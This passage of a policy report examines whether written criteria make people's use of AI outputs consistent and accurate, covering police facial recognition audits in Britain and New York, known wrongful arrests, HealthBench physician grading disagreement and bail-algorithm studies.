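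Some of the judges' discretion also moved to the lawyers. A prosecutor's choice of charge largely determined which box in the sentencing table applied. Most chief probation officers in one survey reported that guilty pleas often came with an agreement on how the guidelines applied, so a judge could follow the table exactly on facts the lawyers had negotiated. Yang found that prosecutors appeared to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. A police rule that requires corroboration could similarly move discretion to the investigator who decides what to record as corroboration.

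### People who review face search results

Research on people who review face searches deals mainly with accuracy, and the first results were poor. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. A person checks whether any face on the software's candidate list is the applicant's. Participants made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% for children. Trained passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

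These results are more than a decade old, and better software may have changed the task. Such software should put the right person on the list more often, but it may also find more convincing lookalikes when that person is not in the database. A later Australian study, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, therefore examined which staff should do the work and how to choose them. Selection seems a sensible focus because ordinary experience helped the passport officers so little. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that some specialists, known as forensic facial examiners, perform exceptionally well. But even professional examiners have had average error rates of around 30% in simulated searches.

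A written criterion can therefore require reviewers to pass a demanding test, such as reaching a minimum score on a realistic list of candidates. That would probably work better than requiring them to attend a course. It should also improve agreement, because reviewers who are usually right will usually reach the same answer.

The information on the screen can affect reviewers as well. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to compare a picture of an offender with three lookalike candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants gave the candidate scored 98 an average rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the one scored 90 and 3.20 for the one scored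 84.

The scores did not change whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose the candidate with each score. Background information had a stronger effect in a second task. The researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the offence, and one as having served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the man said to have been in prison and 23% the man said to have served in the military.

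Biased information can therefore increase agreement without making anyone more accurate. Two reviewers who each picked one of the three faces at random would choose the same man 33% of the time. If both saw the same descriptions and followed the pattern in the experiment, they would agree about 38% of the time, and every choice would still be wrong. A police force that measured only agreement might conclude that showing criminal records to reviewers had helped.

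The experiment had weaknesses. The candidates were white in the task with scores and Black in the task with descriptions, so race, as well as the kind of information, may explain the difference between the two results. Only 14% of participants made fewer than two errors on an attention check. The participants were also not police officers, although many real users have little training either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training.

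Trained fingerprint examiners show similar effects. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the results of database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on the print at the top of the list and identified it more often, whether or not it was the right one. If every examiner sees the same order, they may all lean towards the same print. A force that wants to know whether its reviewers really agree should show each of them the candidates in a different random order, without the scores.

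### Rubrics for generated text

An AI system can also produce text, such as medical advice, which is harder to check against a single number. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, uses rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. Each criterion has points attached for something a good answer should include or avoid, and a grader marks it as met or not met. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

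*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes these rubrics as making judgements "transparent, reproducible, and clinically grounded". Giving each criterion its own mark does make the reasons for a grade easier to see. But HealthBench's developers found that physicians agreed with each other only 55% to 75% of the time, and about as often with the AI model that grades most of the answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 60,896 of the physicians' judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, nearly all from cases with two graders. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases. That is higher than the developers' figures, probably because the developers used a measure that gives more weight to the less common "not met" answers. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two of them would agree in about 65% of cases by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa, which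 corrects for chance agreement, is then roughly 0.36, which is modest for doctors answering a yes-or-no question with the criterion in front of them.

This study gives only limited support to the idea that more specific criteria would reduce disagreement. The criterion being applied accounted for about 16% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgement, such as whether advice was "appropriate", produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. The length of a criterion made no significant difference to disagreement.

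The classification of the wording was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative, and the models' labels matched 80% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.43). The study also only compared existing criteria with each other. A proper test would give similar groups of physicians the same AI answers, with one group using a vague criterion and the other a rewritten version of it.

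Missing information affected agreement more than wording did. Another group of physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by their source of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but make different assumptions when facts about a patient are missing.

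Police reviewers face a similar problem when a file doesn't say how old the candidate's photograph is or where he lived at the time of the crime. One reviewer may dismiss a different hairstyle by assuming the photograph is old, while another takes it as a sign that this is the wrong man. A form that requires these facts before the comparison could improve agreement more than a better definition of "match". But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement in HealthBench, so the form would not settle most disputes.

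Some physicians were consistently stricter than others, but this also explained little of the variation in grades (2.4%). Most of the variation was specific to the case. A physician might be strict about one answer and lenient about the next, while a colleague did the opposite. Studies of judges' average sentences can't detect this kind of disagreement, so much of it may have remained despite the fall in measured disagreement after the sentencing guidelines.

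Medicine also has older examples of experts disagreeing despite detailed written criteria. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression from a published list of symptoms, but in trials of the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, their agreement on the diagnosis had a kappa of only 0.28. Some other diagnoses in the same manual reached 0.60 or more. The difference suggests that agreement depends more on whether two people can observe the same thing than on whether a manual lists it.

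*ClinConsensus* uses a more rigid format. It has exactly 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. A grader still has to decide whether a vague sentence in the answer meets a criterion. If one grader thinks an answer meets 10 criteria and another thinks it meets 9, only the first gives it credit, much as a fingerprint with about 16 points passed or failed depending on the examiner.

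### Where the judgement goes

A criterion is most likely to produce agreement when it leaves few possible answers, depends on something people can observe in the same way, and binds the person who applies it. A match threshold has all these features because a computer applies it, but officers still have to choose which frame of the video to submit, and two frames can return different people. Other criteria leave a gap of the same sort:

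| Criterion | What it settles | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | The lowest score that returns a candidate | Which image to search, and whether the candidate is the right person |
| 16-point standard | How many points an examiner needs | Which marks on the print are points |
| Mandatory sentencing guidelines | The range for each offence level and criminal record | Which charges to bring and which facts to accept |
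| HealthBench rubric | What an answer should contain | Whether a borderline answer contains it |
| Detroit's rule on arrests | That officers need more than a match and a line-up | Whether the other evidence is independent and reliable |

Reviewers applying Detroit's rule should mostly agree about a case with only a match and a line-up, because it is easy to see that there is no other evidence. A list of acceptable evidence would help them agree on more cases, but they could still disagree about what the evidence shows, such as whether a phone that connected to a mast two miles away puts its owner at the scene.

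None of these studies gave the same AI outputs to police officers with and without written criteria. Stewart and Kukucka came closest, but they varied the information about each candidate instead of the criteria for judging it. Researchers could test the effect of criteria with 24 case files, each containing an image of an offender, a list of candidates, their scores and some other evidence. Half of the lists would include the offender. The researchers would randomly divide 150 officers into three equal groups. One group would get no criteria, another would get a general standard such as "reliable corroboration", and the third would get a rule requiring at least one item of evidence that does not depend on appearance.

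Each officer would work alone and decide whether to drop the candidate, investigate further or request an arrest warrant. With 50 officers in a group, researchers could compare 1,225 pairs on each file, but the pairs would overlap, so adding files would help more than adding officers. They would calculate kappa for each group and check the decisions against the truth. If the specific rule raised agreement but stopped most warrants for the real offenders, a force would know what it was giving up for consistency. The researchers would need to know who was guilty in every file. Real investigations can't guarantee that, so the researchers could stage the crimes with volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory used volunteers for its photographs.

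## Are the criteria followed?

An officer who says in an experiment that a match needs corroboration may still skip it on a busy shift. In November 2026 two official reports, one on police in England and Wales and one on police in New York, gave the first detailed outside evidence on how often this might happen with facial recognition. Neither report gives the share of arrests that broke the rules, mainly because the police had not kept the records needed to calculate it.

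### What the British inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) inspects police forces in England and Wales. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked it in November 2025 to examine retrospective searches, and it published its report a year later. The inspection covered police forces and the National Crime Agency, and excluded live cameras and handheld scans. Inspectors looked at policies, training and oversight, and used audit figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council.

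In the official procedure, a trained operator checks a match first, and then the investigating officer checks it. The second check works only if the investigator knows that a match is not evidence. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the statement that accompanied the report, some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes inspectors as saying that some did not know the results were "intelligence rather than evidence". In British policing, intelligence is roughly what American policies call an investigative lead.

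Some investigators acted on potential matches without making enough other enquiries. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches, so a force's average level of knowledge will understate the problem. Suppose half of a force's investigators are experienced, and 5% of them misunderstand what a match means, compared with 40% of the others. Across the force, 22.5% of investigators misunderstand. But if the inexperienced half makes three quarters of the requests, about 31% of results will go to someone who misunderstands them.

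Alongside the report, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

The response rate was so low that these shares may not be typical of all users. People interested in the technology may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and they probably know more than their colleagues. The survey also covered people with access to the database, whereas the inspectors were mainly concerned about investigators who receive the results, many of whom have never run a search. Both points suggest, but do not prove, that the officers who make arrests know less than the survey indicates.

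Officers also broke good practice before the search. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage, reports that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Software with a built-in minimum image standard could reject many of these automatically, but it couldn't enforce a rule on corroboration in the same way, because it can't detect whether an investigator has checked a suspect's alibi.

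### Why nobody can give a rate

Inspectors described the failures in words such as "some" and "a small number of cases", which shows that officers broke the rules but not how often. British police make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year. If only one request in 1,000 led to action without proper checks, that would affect about 300 people a year, arguably a large number despite being a small share of searches.

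Forces would have to record what happened after each search to calculate the true figure, but they often lacked even the information to judge whether the searches helped to solve crimes. Inspectors could not be certain whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. By November 2025, forces had told their national council that they knew of no such arrests, but this is weak reassurance because they don't systematically follow up their searches.

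Big Brother Watch describes two people it says the police wrongly pursued. Officers held Alvi Choudhury for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in north-west London had to go to court. People can also be harmed without being arrested. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of people could have been misidentified, but they infer this from the number of searches, more than half a million between 2018 and 2024, rather than from a count of cases.

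The campaign group also reads the inspection as showing that some officers treated the software's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate. That would be a serious mistake, though the group's phrase is also wrong, because the software scores similarity, not probability.

### The audits that most forces could not show they had done

Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective facial recognition records. The police chiefs' council collected returns on whether they had, and LBC gives the results:

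| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the Police National Database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Twelve forces appear to have audited enough files, counting those that checked more than required. News coverage emphasised that only two had audited the correct number. The categories add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so 28% demonstrably met the requirement. Nine forces, or 21%, had no auditor or one who could not open the records. It is unknown whether the other 22 complied. Some may have done their audits and not sent in the paperwork, so the compliance rate could be anywhere from 28% to 79%.

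Full compliance would still leave a weakness in small forces. One that runs 25,000 searches a year has to audit 250 of them, but one that runs 900 has to audit only nine. If one search in 20 broke the rules, the chance that nine randomly chosen files would all be clean is

0.95⁹ = 0.63

The small force would therefore pass its audit almost two times in three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad search, it would need to check 59 files. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 requests between April 2025 and March 2026, so this problem is not rare. If forces had to audit 1% of searches or 60 files, whichever is larger, a small force would need perhaps a few days a year to do it.

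An auditor who looks only at the search record will also miss the most important failures. The record can show who searched, which picture they used and what reason they gave. The case file, which may be in a different system, shows whether the investigator then found independent evidence.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has audited police facial recognition separately. Its audits check whether a force complies with data protection law, for example whether it has a policy, trains its staff and deletes images on time. Between 2025 and 2026 it completed five audits, one covering South Wales and Gwent together and one each for Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The forces accepted 93 of its 107 recommendations fully and the other 14 in part.

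Ratings varied widely between forces that search the same national database. The ICO rated Greater Manchester's assurance for retrospective searches as only "limited", because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what. Officers there had no local criteria to follow for these searches. The ICO rated West Yorkshire "reasonable". Essex received a "high" rating, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

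The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports some good practice, including that forces generally had a documented legal basis, but concludes that significant improvements are needed. The audits were voluntary, and forces that volunteer may be better organised than those that don't, so practice across the country could be worse than the audits suggest.

A sixth audit, of London's Metropolitan Police, followed in late 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO made 11 recommendations on live cameras and 18 on retrospective searches. The three urgent recommendations all concerned retrospective searches. The force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from overseeing these searches, and the ICO could not confirm that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep the images they had searched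 with. Staff said they searched the national database only after the force's own system had found nothing, but the force had not properly documented this process. The force also kept no official record of how many people had completed its training on live cameras.

The ICO nevertheless gave the force an overall rating of "reasonable" for both uses. A force can receive that rating and still have urgent failings, so quoting it is a weak reply to criticism. The rating also doesn't cover accuracy. Essex had good ratings, but in a test with paid actors its live system identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold the force uses.

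The public can't easily check what the ratings are based on. Computer Weekly found that the published summary of the South Wales and Gwent audit gave each recommendation's priority and the technology it applied to, but no specifics. Police there responded that their use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales, but the audit was not designed to test whether this is true.

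Both British bodies found more problems with retrospective searches than the public debate over live cameras would suggest. Police carry out live deployments in the open, with a van and signs, and the authorising officer has to publish something. An officer can run a retrospective search at a desk in seconds, and the suspect may never learn of it. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) argues that forces with poor governance are unlikely to get the technology right. That presumption is reasonable, but the audits didn't test it because they measured only governance.

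### New York: findings and allegations

New York's police have a more detailed policy than most forces, and the city's Department of Investigation has checked whether they follow part of it. Its report, released on 17 November 2026, found that the NYPD "largely" complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but had broken some of its own rules. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* gives the details.

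The department's Facial Identification Section ran the 26,000 analyses in 2025. Policy requires another examiner to review each candidate, and a supervisor to approve it, before an investigator receives the name. A different unit, the Intelligence Division, also ran searches, and about 33% of those recorded in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them. The watchdog accepted that the written requirement was ambiguous, so some of the division's officers may have believed they were complying. Several units also failed to document reviews by a second examiner, so nobody can now verify whether those reviews took place.

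The department's logs contained 98 approved requests to search photographs held elsewhere, all from its Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau and all sent to US Customs and Border Protection. The approvals did not follow the policy in force at the time. The logs contained no refusals and little explanation of why requests were approved. With so little explanation on file, approval looks more like a formality than a sign that officers asked only when they had a good reason.

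The investigation followed a complaint in August 2025 by the city's main public defence organisation. Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that when the Facial Identification Section finds no match, a unit in the Intelligence Division runs its own search and finds one. If so, an investigator who dislikes the result of one search can ask for another. The watchdog found that separate record systems created a risk of duplicate searches with conflicting results. The alleged practice was therefore possible, but this finding does not establish that officers used it deliberately.

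One allegation has firmer support. An investigator who wanted to identify a pro-Palestinian demonstrator got a city fire department official to run a search with Clearview AI, whose software the police policy did not allow. A judge found that the search "clearly" contravened police policy. The policy applied to the police department's own searches, and the investigator got around it by asking someone outside the department.

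The department says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and one case management system. That should make missing approvals easier to find.

### American arrests, sorted by what failed

Known wrongful arrests in the United States also show several ways written criteria can fail. Courts have tested few of the details, most of which come from the arrested people and their lawyers.

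Sometimes there is no rule to follow. Police arrested Jason Killinger in Reno in September 2023 after a casino's software mistook him for a banned customer, and he alleges that the city had given its officers no policy for such matches. According to Killinger's lawyers, the arresting officer later testified that he should have had corroboration. That would be an admission about the arrest, but whether the city is liable for failing to train the officer is still disputed.

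A rule can also fail when one agency passes a match to another. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. The Fargo detectives had relied on a match from another police force. Fargo's police chief has acknowledged errors in the case. The force that runs a search may assume that the recipient will investigate, while the recipient assumes that the sender has already checked the match. Indiana's policy leaves further investigation to the force that requested the search, so it depends on that force doing it.

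In the Maryland case of Kimberlee Williams, a private investigator reportedly ran the face search that led to her arrest, and the search was not disclosed. Police policies generally govern searches by police, so an investigator for a bank or shop can run one without being bound by such a policy and give police a name. A detective who doesn't ask where the name came from has no reason to treat it as an AI output. A rule could close this gap by requiring officers to ask every outside source whether software produced the identification.

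Jacksonville's sheriff had publicly rejected arrests based on a facial recognition match alone before his deputies' investigation put the wrong man, Jalil Richardson, in jail in March 2026. That rule does not forbid an arrest based on a match and two witnesses, so by its own account the sheriff's office followed it.

New York's corroboration requirement did not stop police from holding Trevis Williams for two days in April 2025 in a public lewdness case, either. Williams told CBS New York that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after seeing evidence that he had been elsewhere, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

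### What a count of known cases can show

The ACLU's list of 15 known wrongful arrests is good evidence that these arrests happen even in places with written policies, but it can't show how often. A case becomes known only if the suspect proves he is innocent, learns that police used facial recognition, and interests a lawyer or journalist. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence will probably never appear on the list.

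The Legal Aid Society, which sees only its own clients in one city, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. Unless most of the seven are also on the ACLU's national list of 15, that list omits many cases.

Comparing cities by these counts would be misleading. Detroit had one known wrongful arrest in 2023, when its police ran 100 searches. If New York had run 26,000 analyses in each of the five years, its seven cases would amount to one for every 18,600. Detroit's rate would then be 186 times New York's, but the real difference in risk is unlikely to be that large. The cities may count searches differently, and more Detroit cases may have come to light because lawyers and reporters there were already looking for them.

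A rising count of known mistakes is equally hard to interpret. New Jersey's requirement to tell defendants about face searches should reveal more mistakes, so the state's count could rise even as its police become more careful.

### Detroit before and after the settlement

Detroit's police force has had two sets of criteria, which can be compared. The first, from 2019, limited facial recognition searches to serious crimes and required officers to treat a match as a lead that needed further investigation. In February 2023 officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. Software had matched her to a woman in surveillance footage, and the victim had then picked her photograph from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the charges. In her lawsuit, Woodruff pointed out that nobody had described the offender as pregnant.

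As in Jacksonville, the arrest was compatible with a ban on relying on a match alone, so better compliance with that kind of rule would not have helped Woodruff. A stricter rule might have helped, and the June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit introduced one. It requires independent evidence before any line-up and senior approval before a warrant request.

Detroit's police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Nine is very few for a city of more than 600,000 people. Per resident, New York's police ran roughly 200 times as many searches in 2025.

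The fall could mean that detectives stopped running searches that were unlikely to help. They may also have given up useful searches because the paperwork was too much trouble, or because one mistake could now bring them before a federal court. Some of the work may have moved to other agencies, as it did when a New York investigator turned to the fire department. Serious crimes with a usable picture may have become less common. The 2024 figure covers six months under the old rules and six under the new ones, and the totals alone don't show when the fall began.

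Police can improve how they use a tool and also mostly stop using it. If 20 of the 100 searches in 2023 correctly identified an offender, and six of the nine in 2025 did, the success rate would have risen from 20% to 67%, but the searches would also identify 14 fewer offenders a year. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many of the 14 the police caught by other means and how many innocent people they left alone, and Detroit's totals include neither figure.

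They can't show that the new rules prevent wrongful arrests either. One known wrongful arrest in 100 searches is a rate of 1%. If nothing had changed except the number of searches, the chance of no wrongful arrest in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would be

0.99³⁷ = 0.69

So fewer searches would be enough to explain even a clean record since the settlement. The best reason to think the rules themselves help is still that they require the kind of evidence that was missing in Woodruff's and Williams's cases. The search totals are good evidence only that the rules, or something else that happened at about the same time, changed what detectives did.

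### When a match may be the whole test

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government records. In late 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. According to Thompson, the officials also said an officer could disregard evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise.

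This account of what officials said comes from one politician, a critic of the agency, and does not show how often officers have acted that way. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, has defended the app as a lawful tool. That doesn't address the claim, since officers can give too much weight to a lawful app. The department could settle the matter by publishing the instructions officers receive on what to do when the app's result conflicts with a person's documents.

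If the congressman is right, officers who ignore a birth certificate are following a criterion, and following it more consistently would produce more wrongful detentions. The criterion would also give a face match far more weight than any police force discussed so far gives it. Even Delhi's police, who treat scores above 80% as positive, do not publicly claim that a match overrides official documents.

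The technology does not require such a rule. London's Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial of handheld face searches on 17 November 2026, with 100 trained officers. According to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*, Mobile Fortify and the London devices use the same NEC algorithm. But in London a potential match does not by itself establish who someone is, and a trained officer has to assess it. A 32-page policy limits when officers may search, and the system keeps an audit log. It is too early to say whether officers in London will follow the policy, but a person with a genuine passport can at least cite a rule.

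### What makes a criterion enforceable

A clear, sensible rule on AI outputs can still be widely ignored if nobody finds out when an officer breaks it. Detecting violations starts with a log, most reliably one that the software makes automatically, with the user, time, image, threshold and results. An officer who has to fill in a form may forget, or may leave out an embarrassing search. New York City's Local Law 55 of 2025 now requires police to keep both the original and the altered version of any image they edit for a search. Investigators had found that the department's software included a paintbrush tool, which the policy did not permit. Without both versions, a reviewer can't tell whether the software matched the offender's face or an examiner's edits.

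The log helps suspects only if someone tells them about it. A defence lawyer has more reason than a busy supervisor to look for a missing step, but disclosure usually comes after charges. A prosecutor who drops a weak case early may never have to hand over the log, so the police may not learn that their rule failed.

Supervision can come before an arrest, which makes it potentially more useful, but supervisors may approve almost everything. New York's experience with street stops shows how far their approval can be from an independent judgement. These stops have no connection with facial recognition, but a federal court has had a monitor checking them for years. In the first half of 2025 supervisors judged 99% of the stops they reviewed to be compliant, while the department's own auditors and the monitor both found substantial non-compliance. Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional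 stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* gives the monitor's assessment:

| Share judged lawful | Specialised patrol teams | Regular patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 83% | 94% |
| Frisks | 69% | 83% |
| Searches | 62% | 79% |

A police force that reported only its supervisors' approvals would have concealed both the problem and the difference between units. One of the specialised teams also went without audits from March 2023 until the department resumed them in March 2026. A single compliance rate for all facial recognition searches could likewise hide how a unit like New York's Intelligence Division differs from the others.

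Audits also deter officers from breaking a rule, but weakly when they are rare. If an officer saves effort g by skipping a check, has a probability q of being caught and would then suffer a penalty L, the rule is worth following on selfish grounds alone only when

q × L > g

Suppose proper corroboration takes three hours and an audit catches 1% of officers who skip it. To deter them, the penalty would have to be as unwelcome as 300 extra hours of work. If the audit caught 20%, a penalty equivalent to 15 hours would be enough. Most officers don't reason this way, and many will corroborate because they don't want to arrest the wrong person. The calculation matters for officers who are confident they already have the right person.

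Consequences don't have to fall on the individual officer. A court can exclude evidence, a city can pay compensation, and a force can withdraw a unit's access to the software until it files complete records. Recommendations are weaker because they aren't binding. New York's police rejected the watchdog's proposals in 2022, and had to adopt similar measures only after the City Council passed Local Law 55. HMICFRS can't compel a chief constable to accept any of its 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy by June 2027, but a force that misses the deadline mainly faces criticism.

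### The figures that would show compliance

A police force could measure compliance directly by starting from arrests instead of searches. It would list every arrest in which a face search had helped identify the suspect, and an outside auditor would draw a random sample. For each arrest, the auditor would check whether the file contained the evidence the policy requires and whether its date showed that officers had it before the arrest. Evidence they found later may prove the suspect's guilt, but it does not make the arrest compliant.

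If 360 of 400 sampled arrests passed, the compliance rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The force should publish that rate by unit, alongside the rate its supervisors reported for the same arrests. A large gap would show that the supervisors were not really checking.

The list of arrests would miss cases in which an officer concealed the search, so the auditor would also need to check each search in the software's automatic log against the case files. Any search missing from the files would need an explanation. The force's own log doesn't record searches by another agency or a private company. To find those, an auditor could sample arrests that supposedly involved no facial recognition and ask how police first got the suspect's name.

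To show what compliance achieves, a police force could also count the people officers questioned, searched or arrested after a match and later ruled out, and the candidates officers dropped for lack of corroboration who were later shown to be guilty. It would need to publish both counts, because the first alone would make its criteria look too weak and the second alone would make them look too strict.

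British forces can't produce most of these figures yet. HMICFRS has given the police chiefs' council until the end of 2027 to set out what information forces must record about retrospective searches, so comparable national figures are unlikely before 2028. West Yorkshire may be able to produce its own figures sooner. Its FaceReveal software manages searches as cases and analyses them, and inspectors singled it out as an effective way to track searches.

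## When people depart from the criteria, do decisions improve?

Suppose an auditor finds that 90% of a police force's arrests followed its criteria. The other 10% might be careless arrests, or cases where an officer knew something important that the criteria didn't cover. To find out, someone has to compare each departure with what would have happened if the officer had followed the criteria. Researchers have attempted this comparison for bail, sentencing and child protection, but not for arrests after a face search.

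### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court soon learns whether he returns and stays out of trouble, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge detains 20 of them because something about them worries her. Police later arrest eight of the 80 she released. If ten of the 20 she detained would have committed crimes, her departures from the recommendation were probably worthwhile. If only one would have, she jailed 19 people unnecessarily. The court's records would be the same in both cases because they don't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

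As in the sentencing studies, researchers can make use of the random assignment of cases to judges. They can use the outcomes of people a lenient judge released to estimate what would have happened if a strict judge had released similar people instead of detaining them.

Researchers can also randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the algorithm's score. Suppose she sees it in 1,000 cases and doesn't in another 1,000. Of the people she releases, 620 stay out of trouble in the first group and 600 in the second. Because the cases were assigned randomly, each group contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Since she released 20 more of them when she saw the score, she needlessly detained about 20 fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in needless detentions without knowing how many there were.

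### Sixty-two bail judges against an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the assignment of judges to study bail in a large American city. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did in 18% of cases. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

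A judge may depart from the recommendations simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed them, which doesn't show how well she predicts risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the same algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, they compared her results with those for the 80% the algorithm ranked safest.

For this comparison, the researchers had to estimate how all the low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released, including those whom judges had detained. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low enough score. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest) against her release rate, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

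The defendants' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random. The 69% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same headline results in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

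The judges apparently did worse than a lottery would have, detaining defendants who were safer on average than those they released. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released went on to misbehave. The researchers estimate that 14.7% would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have misbehaved. But this result is fragile. If the true figure for everyone were 15.7%, one standard error higher, about 15% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and the judges' choices would be little worse than random.

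The researchers point out that the city could lower its rate of misconduct per person released by releasing everyone. Total misconduct would rise, however, from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to misbehave. Following the algorithm at the existing release rate would reduce both the rate and the total.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After another defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent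 offence, the weaker judges began detaining more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants officers to override criteria, but its standard error is 12 points, and setting bail is a different task from identifying a suspect.

A court could try to let only its best judges depart from the recommendations. Judges who did well in one half of the period tended to do well in the other, so their skill was fairly stable. But the researchers considered the estimates too imprecise to rate individual judges, even with an average of about 600 cases each. A police force would have far less data on each officer. An officer whose departures are right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right, and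 would then look as good as one who is right 90% of the time.

### Showing a judge the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. The judge there chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge received Public Safety Assessment scores and a recommendation based on a local matrix. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

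The latest published analysis, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, covers 1,891 cases. The counts in an earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues show how often the judge departed from the recommendation:

| | Judge without the scores (943 cases) | Judge with the scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed or happened to agree with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
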